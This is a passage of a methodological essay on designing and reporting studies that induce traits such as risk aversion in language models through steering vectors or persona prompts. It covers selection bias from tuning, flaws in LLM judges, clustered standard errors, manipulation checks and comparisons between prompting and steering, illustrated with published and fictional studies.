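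The *adversarial* kind requires someone who exploits the measure for their own aims, so it does not apply to a search over layers and strengths, which has no aims. It could become relevant if a researcher trained a model that recognised the test and adapted its answers.

### How much luck there is in the best setting

Suppose a model has 28 layers and the researcher tries five strengths at each, which makes 140 settings. For each setting, a judge rates the caution of the model's answers to 20 questions from 0 to 100. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the average for a setting has a standard error of 20/√20 ≈ 4.5 points.

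Suppose all 140 settings are equally good. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 140 averages will exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard errors, or 12 points. So even if the vector does nothing, the researcher would report a 12-point increase in caution, much as a vector built from noise appears to separate the data it came from.

The table gives the expected excess for other numbers of settings and questions.

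| Equally good settings compared | Excess with 20 questions | Excess with 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 20 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 140 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 14 points | 7 points |

Adding settings increases the excess slowly. The first few comparisons cause most of it, so it is still a problem for a researcher who tried only 20 settings. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the excess.

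Real errors are correlated, because every setting answers the same questions and neighbouring layers produce similar text. If some of the 20 questions bring out caution unusually easily, all the averages rise together, and this does not affect which setting wins. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess becomes

excess ≈ 2.6 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, it is 6 points instead of 12. The shared part of the error can still make all the averages, including the winner's, too high or too low.

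The excess is also smaller if some settings really are better than others. Suppose the true scores of the 140 settings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are again independent. The observed averages then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 4.5²) ≈ 11 points, and the highest lies about 29 points above the mean of all settings. On average, 24 of those points are real and 5 are luck, so choosing that setting was sensible, but its observed score is still too high.

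The researcher can remove this bias by rating the chosen setting on new questions. With 100 of them, the standard error is 2 points and the expected error is zero. Generating new answers to the old questions is not enough, because a setting that won partly by suiting those 20 questions will suit them again. The new questions remove the bias only until she uses the result to change something. If she adjusts the strength after a disappointing score and reruns the test, she is selecting on those questions too.

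### A flaw that new questions do not reveal

Tuning can select for things other than luck. Suppose the judge gives extra points for words such as "careful" and "prudent", regardless of what the answer recommends. The researcher tries three steering strengths, with these hypothetical results.

| Strength | Caution of the advice itself | Extra points for trait words | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
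| 1 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 2 | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| 3 | 55 | 35 | 90 |

She chooses strength 3, which gives the least cautious advice of the three. If she writes 100 new questions but uses the same judge, the rating will again be about 90, because the extra points come from the judge. More questions will make the rating more precise but not more accurate. The harder she searches for a high rating, the more trait words she is likely to get.

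Filtering the contrast set can introduce the same flaw earlier. Suppose half of the model's cautious answers contain a stock warning, and the judge passes 90% of those but only 60% of the rest. Warnings then appear in 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60% of the answers that pass. A stricter cut-off might lower the pass rates to 60% and 10%, which would raise that share to 86%. The steering vector computed from these answers then partly encodes the warnings.

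Chia and colleagues ran a long optimisation of this kind. They steered models towards eight harmful traits, such as playing down distress, and looked for a system prompt that would protect users from the steered models. They started with ten prompts and, in each of ten generations, combined five pairs and altered five others, for a total of roughly 110 prompts. Each time, they kept the prompts that an LLM judge scored highest on replies to people in crisis. In conversations of 20 turns, the steered Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.43 out of 5 without a protective prompt, 2.66 with the best of three generic prompts and 2.88 with the optimised one.

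The crisis rubric gives top marks only to replies that contain certain elements, such as a local crisis line, a question about the person's crisis plan and a follow-up question. Those elements may well help someone in distress, but a prompt could also raise scores by making the model include them in replies that remain cold or reinforce the person's despair. Testing on longer conversations removes some of the luck in the selection, but scoring them with the same rubric would reward the same elements again. An independent measure, such as ratings by clinicians who had not seen the rubric, could distinguish replies that help from replies that only contain the listed elements.

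A researcher can check for over-optimisation by recording both the judge's rating and a measure she does not tune on, such as choices between gambles, at several points in the search. If both rise at first and then only the rating keeps rising, she should stop at the point where the other measure stopped rising. She has then used those gambles to decide when to stop, so she needs different ones for the final test. A similar gap between measures can appear without any search if training resembles the instrument, as with the fine-tuned models that did well on an inventory and worse on written scenarios.

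### What published pipelines reused

The table lists what five studies selected with a trait score and which questions and judges they reused.

| Study | What a trait score selected | What was reused | What was separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | One of five layers | Apparently the same held-out questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, for choosing the layer and for the reported trait scores | The questions for building the vectors, and an external benchmark that GPT-4o judged |
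| Chia and colleagues | Answers for the contrast set, a layer for each trait, and two of 43 combined settings | GPT-4.1-mini and a pool of 40 questions per trait, with no separate selection questions described | Messages from people in crisis, scored by other OpenAI judges with other rubrics |
| Wu and Henriksson | Answers for the contrast set | Nothing in the final test | School examination questions, graded by GPT-5.2 |
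| *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* | The layer for steering two traits at once | gpt-oss-20b as judge throughout, although it was also one of the two models under study | A psychologist's opinion on which clinical traits are desirable |
| Newsham and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | The schedules |

The reuse in *PERSONA* probably did little harm. *PERSONA* chose one layer for ten traits, using about 20 questions per trait. If ratings vary by 20 points across questions, the average over 200 answers has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the best of five equally good layers would score about 1.6 points too high by chance. The chosen layer averaged 71.4, and the next best averaged 56.9. Chance cannot explain that 14.5-point lead, although a flaw in the judge still could.

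Luck had more chance to affect the settings Chia and colleagues chose. After choosing a layer for each trait, they compared 43 combinations of a steering strength and a limit on the dimensions the vectors could use. For each model, they kept one combination for its strong traits and another for its coherence. When they rated the traits separately, the strong-trait combination scored higher than the coherent one on all eight traits in two of the models. But in Qwen3-14B it scored lower on all seven traits they tested, by up to 22 points. Luck might reverse the order of two similar settings, but a reversal this large and consistent seems more likely to come from swapped columns or a difference between the two sets of ratings. The strong-trait combination did more harm in the crisis scores, as expected, which supports a swap.

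The same study may show the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. The researchers accepted a layer only if its text scored at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. The strong-trait version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 77.9 when it answered single messages but only 41.9 across 20-turn conversations. Its crisis score in those conversations was 1.8, compared with 3.7 for the unsteered model. The rubric penalizes irrelevant replies as well as harmful ones, so incoherence may explain part of that gap. Incoherence is a weaker explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, whose crisis score fell from 4.1 to 2.3 while its coherence stayed at 83.6.

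The crisis messages were new material, which protects the outcome from chance effects in the selection. But the rubric still overlaps with the induced traits. One of those traits is minimising emotional distress, and the rubric penalises replies that invalidate distress, so a low crisis score is partly a second manipulation check.

### Three sets of questions

A researcher can keep selection from biasing the result by dividing her questions into three sets. She builds the vector from the answers to the *extraction* questions, uses the *selection* questions to choose the wording, layer and strength, and after fixing these, rates the model once on the *test* questions. *PERSONA* divided 40 questions per trait into 20 for extraction and 20 for validation, which left no third set for the reported scores.

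The test set should usually be the largest, because the precision of the published figure depends on it. For the cautious model, she might use 40 questions for extraction, 40 for selection and 100 for the test. A language model can easily write more questions, but if it wrote the first two sets, a different author should write the third. She should also keep all the questions on a topic in the same set. If she tunes on one question about selling a house and tests on another, the test contains a near-copy of something she tuned on.

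How a researcher divides the material between tuning and testing determines what the test can show. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained a single set of extra weights to steer models towards many concepts. Their internal test set contained new concepts but the same instructions as the training set, so it could not be used to test how the method handles new instructions. They tested that on external benchmarks, with no further tuning for any of them.

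On one of these, a benchmark for the Big Five traits, Jafari and colleagues compared their method with the best previously reported one. Both methods scored between 4.84 and 4.96 out of 5 on all six models, and each scored higher on three. The test was separate from the tuning, but it was too easy to show a difference between the methods. A researcher can avoid this by checking that a strong direct instruction does not already reach the maximum score on the selection questions.

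### Doing without selection

Fixing every setting in advance avoids selection luck. Wu and Henriksson fixed both the layer and the steering strength this way. But a fixed setting may be too weak for one model and too strong for another. Their steering changed Qwen3-4B's examination scores by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. It changed Qwen3-32B's scores by an average of only 0.02, and the effect on that model was not significant in any condition.

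They report no check of the traits after steering, so the result for Qwen3-32B could mean either that the traits changed without affecting the answers or that the setting was too weak to change the traits. The result for Qwen3-4B is also ambiguous. Steering towards the opposite of each trait lowered the scores too, which suggests that the vector was too strong and caused general damage. Checking the traits on separate questions would have helped explain both results, without introducing any selection as long as the settings stayed the same.

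Another option is to average over settings. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* classifies single traits by the average effect of steering over all the candidate layers. This average understates the effect at the best layer, but it avoids selecting a layer whose result was high by chance.

The paper's test of trait pairs is more vulnerable to bias from tuning, because it counts a trait as weakened if its score under joint steering is more than 20 points below its maximum when steered alone. If that maximum is the best of several layers and strengths, it is likely to be too high, and joint steering will seem to weaken the trait even when it has no effect. If the maximum is 6 points too high, a true drop of 15 points would be recorded as 21 and cross the threshold. Measuring each trait alone again, at the layer and strength used in the joint test, would give a fair baseline.

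### Second judges and human raters

Using separate questions does not correct a flawed judge, so the researcher also has to test the judge. The easiest way is to have another developer's model rate the same answers. *PERSONA* compared GPT-4.1-mini's ratings with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten traits at four steering strengths. The three models' average ratings never differed by more than 3.4 points on the 100-point scale.

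This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one company's model explains the results. But all three judges may well share a flaw, since they were trained on similar text and used the same rubric. For example, if they all treat the word "careful" as a sign of caution, their scores will agree closely but be wrong.

When a model judges its own answers, the comparison with a second judge must also include those answers. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, gpt-oss-20b rated its own answers as well as those of Qwen3-8B. The paper validated its ratings against GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits, but used text from a third model to keep self-grading out of the comparison. The two judges' ratings followed similar trends. To find out whether gpt-oss-20b favours its own text, both judges would have to rate text that it wrote.

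A steered model is an even less suitable judge of its own answers if the vector is still active, because the vector can change how the model grades as well as how it answers. Wu and Henriksson asked steered models to grade exam answers and found that steering gpt-oss-20b away from "evil" raised the average grade it gave from 0.53 to 0.76. The average grades given by the two Qwen models shifted by at most 0.03.

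Human raters provide a more independent comparison. For *PERSONA*, three experts with doctorates in AI or sociology rated 200 answers, 20 for each trait, without seeing the steering strength or anyone else's ratings. The correlation between GPT-4.1-mini's ratings and the experts' average ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across traits, with a mean of 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings had the same mean correlation. The average rating was 3.28 out of 5 for both models and 3.29 for the experts.

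These figures are good evidence that the judge can tell strongly steered text from unsteered text. They are weaker evidence that it can detect small differences, because the 20 answers for each trait came from four strengths and so varied widely. If the experts' average is exactly right, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the correlation is 1.1/√(1.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.91. Among answers at a single strength, where the standard deviation of the true ratings might be 0.4, the correlation would be only 0.62, and this is the figure a researcher needs when choosing between two similar settings.

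The experts also used the judge's rubric, so if it defines a trait badly, they will make the same mistakes as the judge. Asking a few raters to apply their own understanding of risk aversion, without the rubric, would test the definition too.

Even perfect agreement with human raters would show only that the judge reads the answers correctly. Suppose the researcher tuned her vector on questions about investments, and it made the model cautious about investments and nothing else. Experts will correctly rate its answers about investments as cautious, and the judge will agree. Their ratings cannot show how the model would answer questions about health or travel, or whether the researcher had already used the same investment questions to choose the vector's strength.

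The choice of questions may matter a great deal. On the questions from *PERSONA*'s own pipeline, all three judges agreed that the vector for self-interest had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored about 21 out of 100 at the highest strength. On the external benchmark, a steered Llama 3 8B scored 4.75 out of 5 for the same end of the agreeableness scale. The models and judges also differed, so the questions may not explain the gap. Still, the judges' close agreement on the first set was no indication of the second result.

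### Whether a judge notices a change in the trait

A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reasons, because cautious answers usually contain cautious words. To separate the two, the researcher can edit answers so that only one of them changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges in this way on a different property, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They measured two rates:

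S = share of edits that leave the property alone after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of edits that change the property after which the verdict changes

Both S and R are necessary. A judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has an S of 1 but an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse.

Three people decided whether each edit had changed the claim, since a language model might miss the same things as the judges. Chen and colleagues then asked seven judges for graded scores and converted these to verdicts with cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the real changes, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

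The method also applies to judges of caution, as does the finding that a judge can be very consistent and still miss most of the changes it is supposed to detect. The rates themselves are not estimates for those judges, because the edits were often only a word or two, whereas strong steering can change a whole answer, and all seven judges were relatively cheap models.

For the gamble study, the researcher could start from the answer "I'd be careful here and take the sure $40, because the flip might leave me with nothing" and edit it as follows.

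| Edited answer | What changed | Rating for caution should |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd be careful here, but I'd take the flip, even though it might leave me with nothing" | The choice | Fall |
| "I'd take the sure $40, because the flip might leave me with nothing" | The trait word | Stay about the same |
| "Because the flip might leave me with nothing, I'd be careful here and take the sure $40" | The order | Stay about the same |

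If removing "careful" lowers the rating more than reversing the choice does, the judge is unsuitable for tuning a vector, even if it agrees closely with other judges.

People should check these edits as well. Chen and colleagues wanted some edits to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch, a majority of the annotators thought the claim had changed. Even after a filter removed such phrases, the annotators disagreed too often about the edits that added length, so the researchers excluded those edits. Some readers may also feel that "careful" adds real caution to an answer, and the researcher should check this before she counts it against the judge.

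She can also compare the judge's agreement with people to that of a cruder method. Chen and colleagues took sets of labels that researchers use to validate judges and trained simple predictors on them, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two replies, the predictors matched 67.4% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Another benchmark, RewardBench, limits the length of the preferred replies to counter a bias towards long ones. As a result, choosing the shorter reply was right 59.7% of the time.

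For the cautious model, the crude method could be a count of words like "careful" and "safe". If that count correlates at 0.85 with the experts' ratings, a judge's correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence that the judge responds to much besides those words. The researcher would then have to compare the judge with the experts on answers that combine cautious wording with a risky choice, or the reverse.

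## Designing, interpreting and reporting a complete study

In a fictional study, a researcher tests whether making a model more risk-averse makes it choose the safe option more often in gambles. She asks twelve people, working separately, to write cautious and bold system prompts and 40 questions about everyday decisions. Each person's material forms one contrast set and yields one steering vector. None of the questions offers money at stated odds, because the outcome measure uses gambles of that form.

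| Other material | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 40 new questions, with an LLM judge | Selection set, for choosing one layer and one strength for all twelve vectors |
| DOSPERT without its financial items | Held-out questionnaire |
| The simulated warehouse, in one version where extra stock prevents shortages and another where it may spoil | Held-out behavioural check |
| 200 gambles, with the sure sum listed first in half of them | Outcome measure |
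| 50 choices between identical gambles, and 50 in which one option pays more whatever happens | Neutral choices, as negative control outcomes |
| 100 questions about the average payoff of a gamble | Capability items |

Each measure runs in its own conversation, with the same vectors and settings.

### Setting the criteria before the test

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends preregistering the prompt variations, model version, temperature, planned analyses and limits of the claims. Because researchers usually develop prompts by trial and error, it suggests registering in stages. The researcher first registers how she will build and tune the vectors. After she has fixed the layer and strength, but before she opens the test material, she registers the criteria in the table. The last column shows hypothetical results.

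| Measure | Criterion | Average over twelve vectors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | At least 0.3 SD more cautious, with an interval above zero | 0.8 SD (0.4 to 1.2) |
| Warehouse | More stock in one version and less in the other, each by at least 25% of the effect of a direct instruction to avoid risk | 40% and 35% of the instruction's effect |
| Gambles | "Changed" if the interval excludes zero, "unchanged" if it includes zero and stays within 10 points of it, otherwise "inconclusive" | 12 points more safe choices (5 to 19) |
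| Neutral choices | Whole interval within 5 points of zero | Worse option: 2 points more (0 to 4). First-listed option: 1 point more (−2 to 4) |
| Payoff questions | Whole interval within 5 points of zero | 2 points fewer correct (0 to 4) |

One SD here is the standard deviation of people's scores on the same questionnaire items. The criteria for the controls require a narrow interval because a wide interval that includes zero might not rule out a large side effect.

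She also has to decide how to combine the criteria. If she claimed success whenever at least one of five independent tests was significant at the 5% level, she would claim it 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵) for a vector that did nothing. She instead requires both checks and all the controls to pass before she attributes a change in the gambles to risk aversion, so adding a measure makes the claim harder to reach.

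### Why 600 answers can count as 55

Suppose she had built only 3 vectors and tested each on 200 gambles. She would have 600 answers, but those produced with the same vector share its peculiarities. One vector might also encode politeness, for example, and another a liking for round numbers. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance in the answers that comes from differences between vectors. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses it to calculate the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

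design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B, the number of answers per vector, is 200. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 199 = 10.95, so the 600 answers carry as much information as 600/10.95 ≈ 55 independent ones. Adding more gambles would hardly help, because 3 vectors can never carry more information than 3/0.05 = 60 independent answers.

Even 55 is too high, because 3 vectors give a poor estimate of how much vectors differ. Anglin's correction multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)², where z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding value of the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. For 3 vectors, t is 4.30, which reduces the effective sample size to about 11 answers.

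The table applies this to a rise in safe choices from 50% to 62%, treating the 50% as known exactly.

| Design | Effective answers | After correction for few vectors | 95% interval for the 12-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 answers, wrongly treated as independent | 600 | 600 | 8 to 16 |
| 3 vectors, 200 gambles each | 55 | 11 | −16 to 40 |
| 12 vectors, 50 gambles each | 174 | 138 | 4 to 20 |
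| 12 vectors, 200 gambles each | 219 | 174 | 5 to 19 |

She learns far more from 600 answers if they come from 12 vectors instead of 3. Once she has 12 vectors, quadrupling the number of gambles adds very little.

The value of ρ in this example is assumed, and real values can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found an intraclass correlation of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent answers. The study also estimated the design effect separately within each condition, because pooling the conditions treats the effect under study as variation between prompts. For one comparison, pooling would have raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

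The researcher can avoid estimating ρ by calculating the rise in safe choices for each vector and analysing the twelve rises as twelve observations. This gives the same interval when every vector has the same number of gambles. If she prefers a bootstrap, she should resample the vectors and then the answers within each. In Anglin's simulations with 20 clusters of about 30 texts, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 94.7% of the time with this two-stage method and 91.7% when only whole clusters were resampled.

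Whether vectors are the right unit depends on the researcher's claim. If she only wants to know what one vector does, the gambles are the units, and 200 of them may be enough. If she wants to draw conclusions about risk aversion, her vectors are a sample of the many ways to induce it, and repeating the same prompt doesn't enlarge that sample. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes, repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from different people.

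The gambles can form clusters too. If she writes 20 scenarios and varies the amounts in each to get 200 gambles, the answers to gambles from the same scenario will tend to be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) handles this with a clustered standard error, which adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster. If the scores in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation. Using the same gambles with and without steering helps because differences in the gambles' attractiveness then cancel out.

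### Four combinations of check and outcome

The researcher's checks passed and the choices changed, but she should have planned for the other combinations as well.

| Checks | Gambles | Explanations that remain | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Changed | Risk aversion changed the choices; a side effect changed them; the checks passed because of shared material | More controls for likely side effects, and a different kind of manipulation |
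| Passed | Unchanged | Risk aversion does not affect these choices; the pass was false; the gambles cannot register a change | A direct instruction to avoid risk, on the same gambles; a more distant check |
| Failed | Changed | A side effect changed the choices; the checks are insensitive; the manipulation affects only decisions about money | A direct instruction on the checks; a financial decision in another form |
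| Failed | Unchanged | The manipulation was too weak; the code never added the vector; none of the measures is sensitive | A test of the code, then stronger steering, tuned on the selection questions and tested on new ones |

In the first row, the steered model scored 2 points lower on the payoff questions, so worse arithmetic might account for about 2 of the 12 points. Its preference for the first-listed option hardly changed, and she had balanced the order of the options. A side effect she did not measure could still be responsible.

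A passed manipulation check with unchanged choices is evidence against the hypothesis only if the gambles could have shown an effect. If the unsteered model already took the sure sum 97% of the time, steering could raise that rate by at most 3 points. The estimate must also be precise. With 3 vectors, an average change of zero would come with an interval of about −28 to 28 points, so the result would be inconclusive rather than evidence of no change.

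Results are easiest to misreport when the manipulation check fails but choices change, because the study has the effect its author hoped for. Suppose questionnaire scores had moved by 0.1 SD and the warehouse stock had not changed, but safe choices had risen by 12 points. The researcher could report that her vectors increase safe choices in gambles, which might be useful, but not that risk aversion caused the increase.

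When neither measure moves, the hypothesis remains untested. She may tune the vectors again, but the next test needs new questions.

### Keeping the runs that fail the check

Researchers often drop the runs that fail a check, but this can create an effect where there is none, as the example of the ineffective prompt showed. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped participants who failed a manipulation check. They show that this can bias the result even if equal numbers fail in every condition, because different kinds of participants may fail in each condition.

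To adapt their counterexample, suppose a researcher prompts simulated characters to be either cautious or bold, and a run passes if the model describes the character as having the prompted trait. The characters fall into three groups of equal size.

| Passes with the cautious prompt | Passes with the bold prompt | Choice with either prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Safe |
| No | Yes | Gamble |
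| Yes | Yes | Gamble |

The prompts don't change any of the choices, and two-thirds of the runs in each condition pass the manipulation check. But among the runs that pass, half end in the safe choice with the cautious prompt and none do with the bold one. Excluding the runs that fail therefore produces a spurious difference of 50 percentage points.

Aronow and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with about 2,700 participants. In two of the conditions, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed the check. Women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one condition and 63.7% in the other. Dropping participants who failed had weakened the original study's findings, so the bias does not always favour the hypothesis.

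They also calculate bounds on the effect among participants who would pass in any condition. Suppose 80% of runs pass with each prompt, and the passing runs choose safely 65% of the time with the cautious prompt and 50% with the bold one. As few as three-quarters of the passing runs in each condition might be ones that would pass with both prompts. Depending on which runs those are, the cautious prompt could change their rate of safe choices by anywhere from −13 to 53 percentage points relative to the bold one.

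The researcher should therefore compare all the runs she assigned to each condition, whether or not they passed the manipulation check. This comparison estimates the *intent-to-treat* effect. If she wants to exclude weak vectors, she can screen them out with the selection questions before the test begins. Passing that screen is then part of how she defines her manipulation.

Refusals and unreadable answers need the same care, because the manipulation may have caused them. Suppose the steered model refuses 10% of the gambles and chooses the safe option in 62% of the rest. Its share of safe choices across all the gambles is then 56% if no refusal counts as safe and 66% if every refusal does, and she should report both figures.

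### The effect per unit of the trait

Steering raised safe choices by 12 points and the questionnaire score by 0.8 SD, so the researcher might divide 12 by 0.8 to get an effect of 15 points per SD of risk aversion. She could then compare her vectors with a stronger or weaker manipulation. Economists use the same ratio when they treat a randomly assigned treatment as an *instrumental variable*, a source of variation in something they cannot assign directly.

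The ratio has the intended meaning only if the manipulation affects the choices solely through risk aversion, an assumption called the *exclusion restriction*. The questionnaire also has to measure the change in risk aversion correctly. Let T be the true change in the trait in SDs, b its effect on safe choices per SD, s any side effect on the choices, and c the part of the questionnaire shift that comes from shared material. Then

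ratio = (bT + s) / (T + c)

All four situations in the next table produce her data exactly.

| Situation | T | c | s | Ratio | True effect per SD, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| A side effect adds 4 points | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Shared wording produces half of the questionnaire shift | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Risk aversion did not change at all | 0 | 0.8 | 12 | 15 | Unknown |

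A circular check on its own makes the trait's effect look too small, because it inflates the questionnaire shift by which the change in choices is divided. If shared wording produced the whole questionnaire shift and the choices stayed the same, the ratio would be zero, and a researcher might conclude that risk aversion has no effect on gambling even though she never induced it. When a side effect also changes the choices, the estimate can be too large or too small.

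Aronow and colleagues recommend caution with this kind of estimate, because researchers cannot verify the exclusion restriction directly from the data and the design usually cannot guarantee it. Twelve vectors allow a partial test. If the assumptions hold and the effect is linear, a vector that shifts the questionnaire by 0.4 SD should add about 6 safe choices per hundred, and one that shifts it by 1.2 SD should add about 18. Plotted, the vectors would lie near a line through the origin. If vectors that leave the questionnaire unchanged still add 8 safe choices per hundred, something other than the measured trait is affecting the choices. The test misses any flaw that grows in proportion to the trait, such as stock phrases that all twelve authors used.

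### Validating a persona on the task itself

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, examined whether agents with different attitudes to risk move towards each other's choices. Each agent, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, chose among nine numbered locations. An agent earned L² points at location L, but a predator attacked more often at higher-numbered locations, and an agent lost 10 points when attacked. The agents had to learn the chances of an attack from experience. They played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner, in which both were placed at the midpoint of their two choices.

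The researchers wrote eight persona texts, none of which mentioned the task, and tested each with 50 agents in a separate study. The agents played only the individual phase. From each agent's choices, the researchers estimated θ, the exponent that converts points into subjective value. A θ below 1 indicates risk aversion and above 1, risk-seeking. They kept three texts for the main study, with average θ values of 0.33 ("averse"), 0.70 ("neutral") and 1.40 ("risky").

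This is good evidence that the texts change where an agent forages. The 95% intervals for the three averages are no wider than about 0.15 and do not overlap, so luck in choosing three texts out of eight cannot explain the differences. New agents in the main study also behaved as expected, with average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2 when they played alone. A study of compromise needs partners who start from different positions, so the check may not need to show more than this.

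The validation does not establish that the texts induced a general attitude to risk, because it used the same locations, rewards and predators as the main study. A text that told the agent to lean towards "the bolder option" could have just led it to choose higher-numbered locations. Choices between lotteries, or a version of the game in which lower numbers are riskier, would test this.

The labels are also uncertain. The "averse" text described risk neutrality, since it defined the best choice as the one with the highest average payoff and instructed the agent to weigh gains and losses evenly. Two other texts did instruct agents to avoid risk, but every agent given them stayed at location 1 throughout, so the researchers dropped them as inert. The reported correlation of 0.94 between a text's intended level and θ covers five of the eight texts, including the two dropped texts but not the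 one used as "averse".

The estimated learning rate differed as well as θ. It was 0.94 for averse agents, 0.89 for neutral ones and 0.45 for risky ones. Okada and colleagues preferred these texts partly because personas based on the Big Five also shifted the learning parameters, but their figures show such shifts with every type of persona they tried. The estimates may be unreliable for agents that rarely leave one part of the range, so the learning may not have changed. Either way, the check does not show that the texts affected only risk preference.

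This matters for one of the main findings. In human pairs, the bolder partner moved further towards the other (0.54 locations, against 0.34 for the cautious partner). Among the agents, the cautious partner moved further (0.67 against 0.36). Attitude to risk might explain the reversal, but so might other differences between the texts. The risky text also described the agent as able to handle risk, and that confidence could make an agent less willing to move. It also gave a clear direction, whereas the averse text asked for balance and may have left more room to follow a partner. Because each level had only one text, running more agents could not separate these explanations. Using several texts per level could separate them, if some left out the claim that the agent can handle risk.

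The record of the individual phase stayed in the prompt when the agents played with a partner. An agent could therefore have stayed near its old location to be consistent with its earlier choices, regardless of its persona. Removing the persona after the individual phase while keeping the record would show how much the record alone affects the agents' choices.

### Why a different kind of manipulation helps

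All twelve vectors in the fictional study might share a side effect of steering, and twelve persona prompts might share a side effect of prompting. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls results from prompting alone weak evidence that a model uses a psychological construct, because a model that responds only to surface wording could behave the same way.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, compared prompting and steering using the same personas. They induced 24 combinations of Big Five traits in four models, made roughly 380 harmful requests, and used a safety classifier to measure how often the models answered unsafely.

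| Model | Unsafe answers with a persona prompt | Unsafe answers with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

The results of prompting and steering conflicted most for a conscientious and agreeable persona on Llama. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of the requests when Li and colleagues induced the persona with a prompt and to 81.8% when they induced it by steering. A researcher who had used only prompts would have concluded that these traits make the model safer, the opposite of what steering alone would have suggested.

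To test whether steering had simply induced the traits more strongly than prompting, Li and colleagues had a judge rate how clearly the model expressed each persona in answers to 50 harmless prompts. The steering strength that best matched the prompted personas was the one they had already used. The match was approximate because they chose a single strength for three personas. The average remaining gap was 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, which seems too small to explain a change from 3.8% to 81.8%. For a persona low in conscientiousness, the rate fell from 41.4% with a prompt to 29.5% with steering, so steering did not make every persona less safe.

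The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that steering reverses the ranking of the personas. Across the 24 personas, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.37 on Llama (p = 0.074) and 0.24 on Gemma (p = 0.26). A stronger correlation of −0.90 came from only five personas. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help show how much of Llama's 61.8% comes from the traits rather than from any large change to the activations.

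In the study of gambles, the researcher could add twelve cautious persona prompts written by people who did not work on the contrast sets. If the same people wrote both, shared wording could make the two methods agree. Suppose the prompts shift the questionnaire by 1.6 SD. If they also raise safe choices by about 24 points, they match the vectors' 15 points per SD. Risk aversion is then a more likely explanation, because the side effects of prompting and steering would have to coincide to produce the same ratio. If the prompts raise safe choices by only 4 points, the ratio is 2.5 points per SD, and at least one method is affecting the questionnaire or the gambles through something other than risk aversion. She should then report the results for each method separately instead of averaging them.

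### What to report

Readers need the following to judge a study of this kind:

- the full text of every prompt, contrast set, questionnaire, rubric and task, with its author and any material it shares with the others;
- the model version, sampling settings, layer and steering strength;
- every prompt and setting that the researchers tried and abandoned, and the questions they used to choose among them;
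- the criteria for each measure, the date they were fixed, and a label on any analysis added later;
- the number of independently built manipulations, the result for each, and an interval that allows for clustering;
- the score on each check, beside the score that a direct instruction produces;
- the outcome for all runs, including those that failed a check, with the number of refusals and unreadable answers;
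- the results for neutral choices and capability items, with intervals;
- the assumptions behind any effect per unit of the trait;
- the narrowest description of the induced change that fits all the results, such as "more safe choices in gambles" where the evidence does not support "risk aversion".
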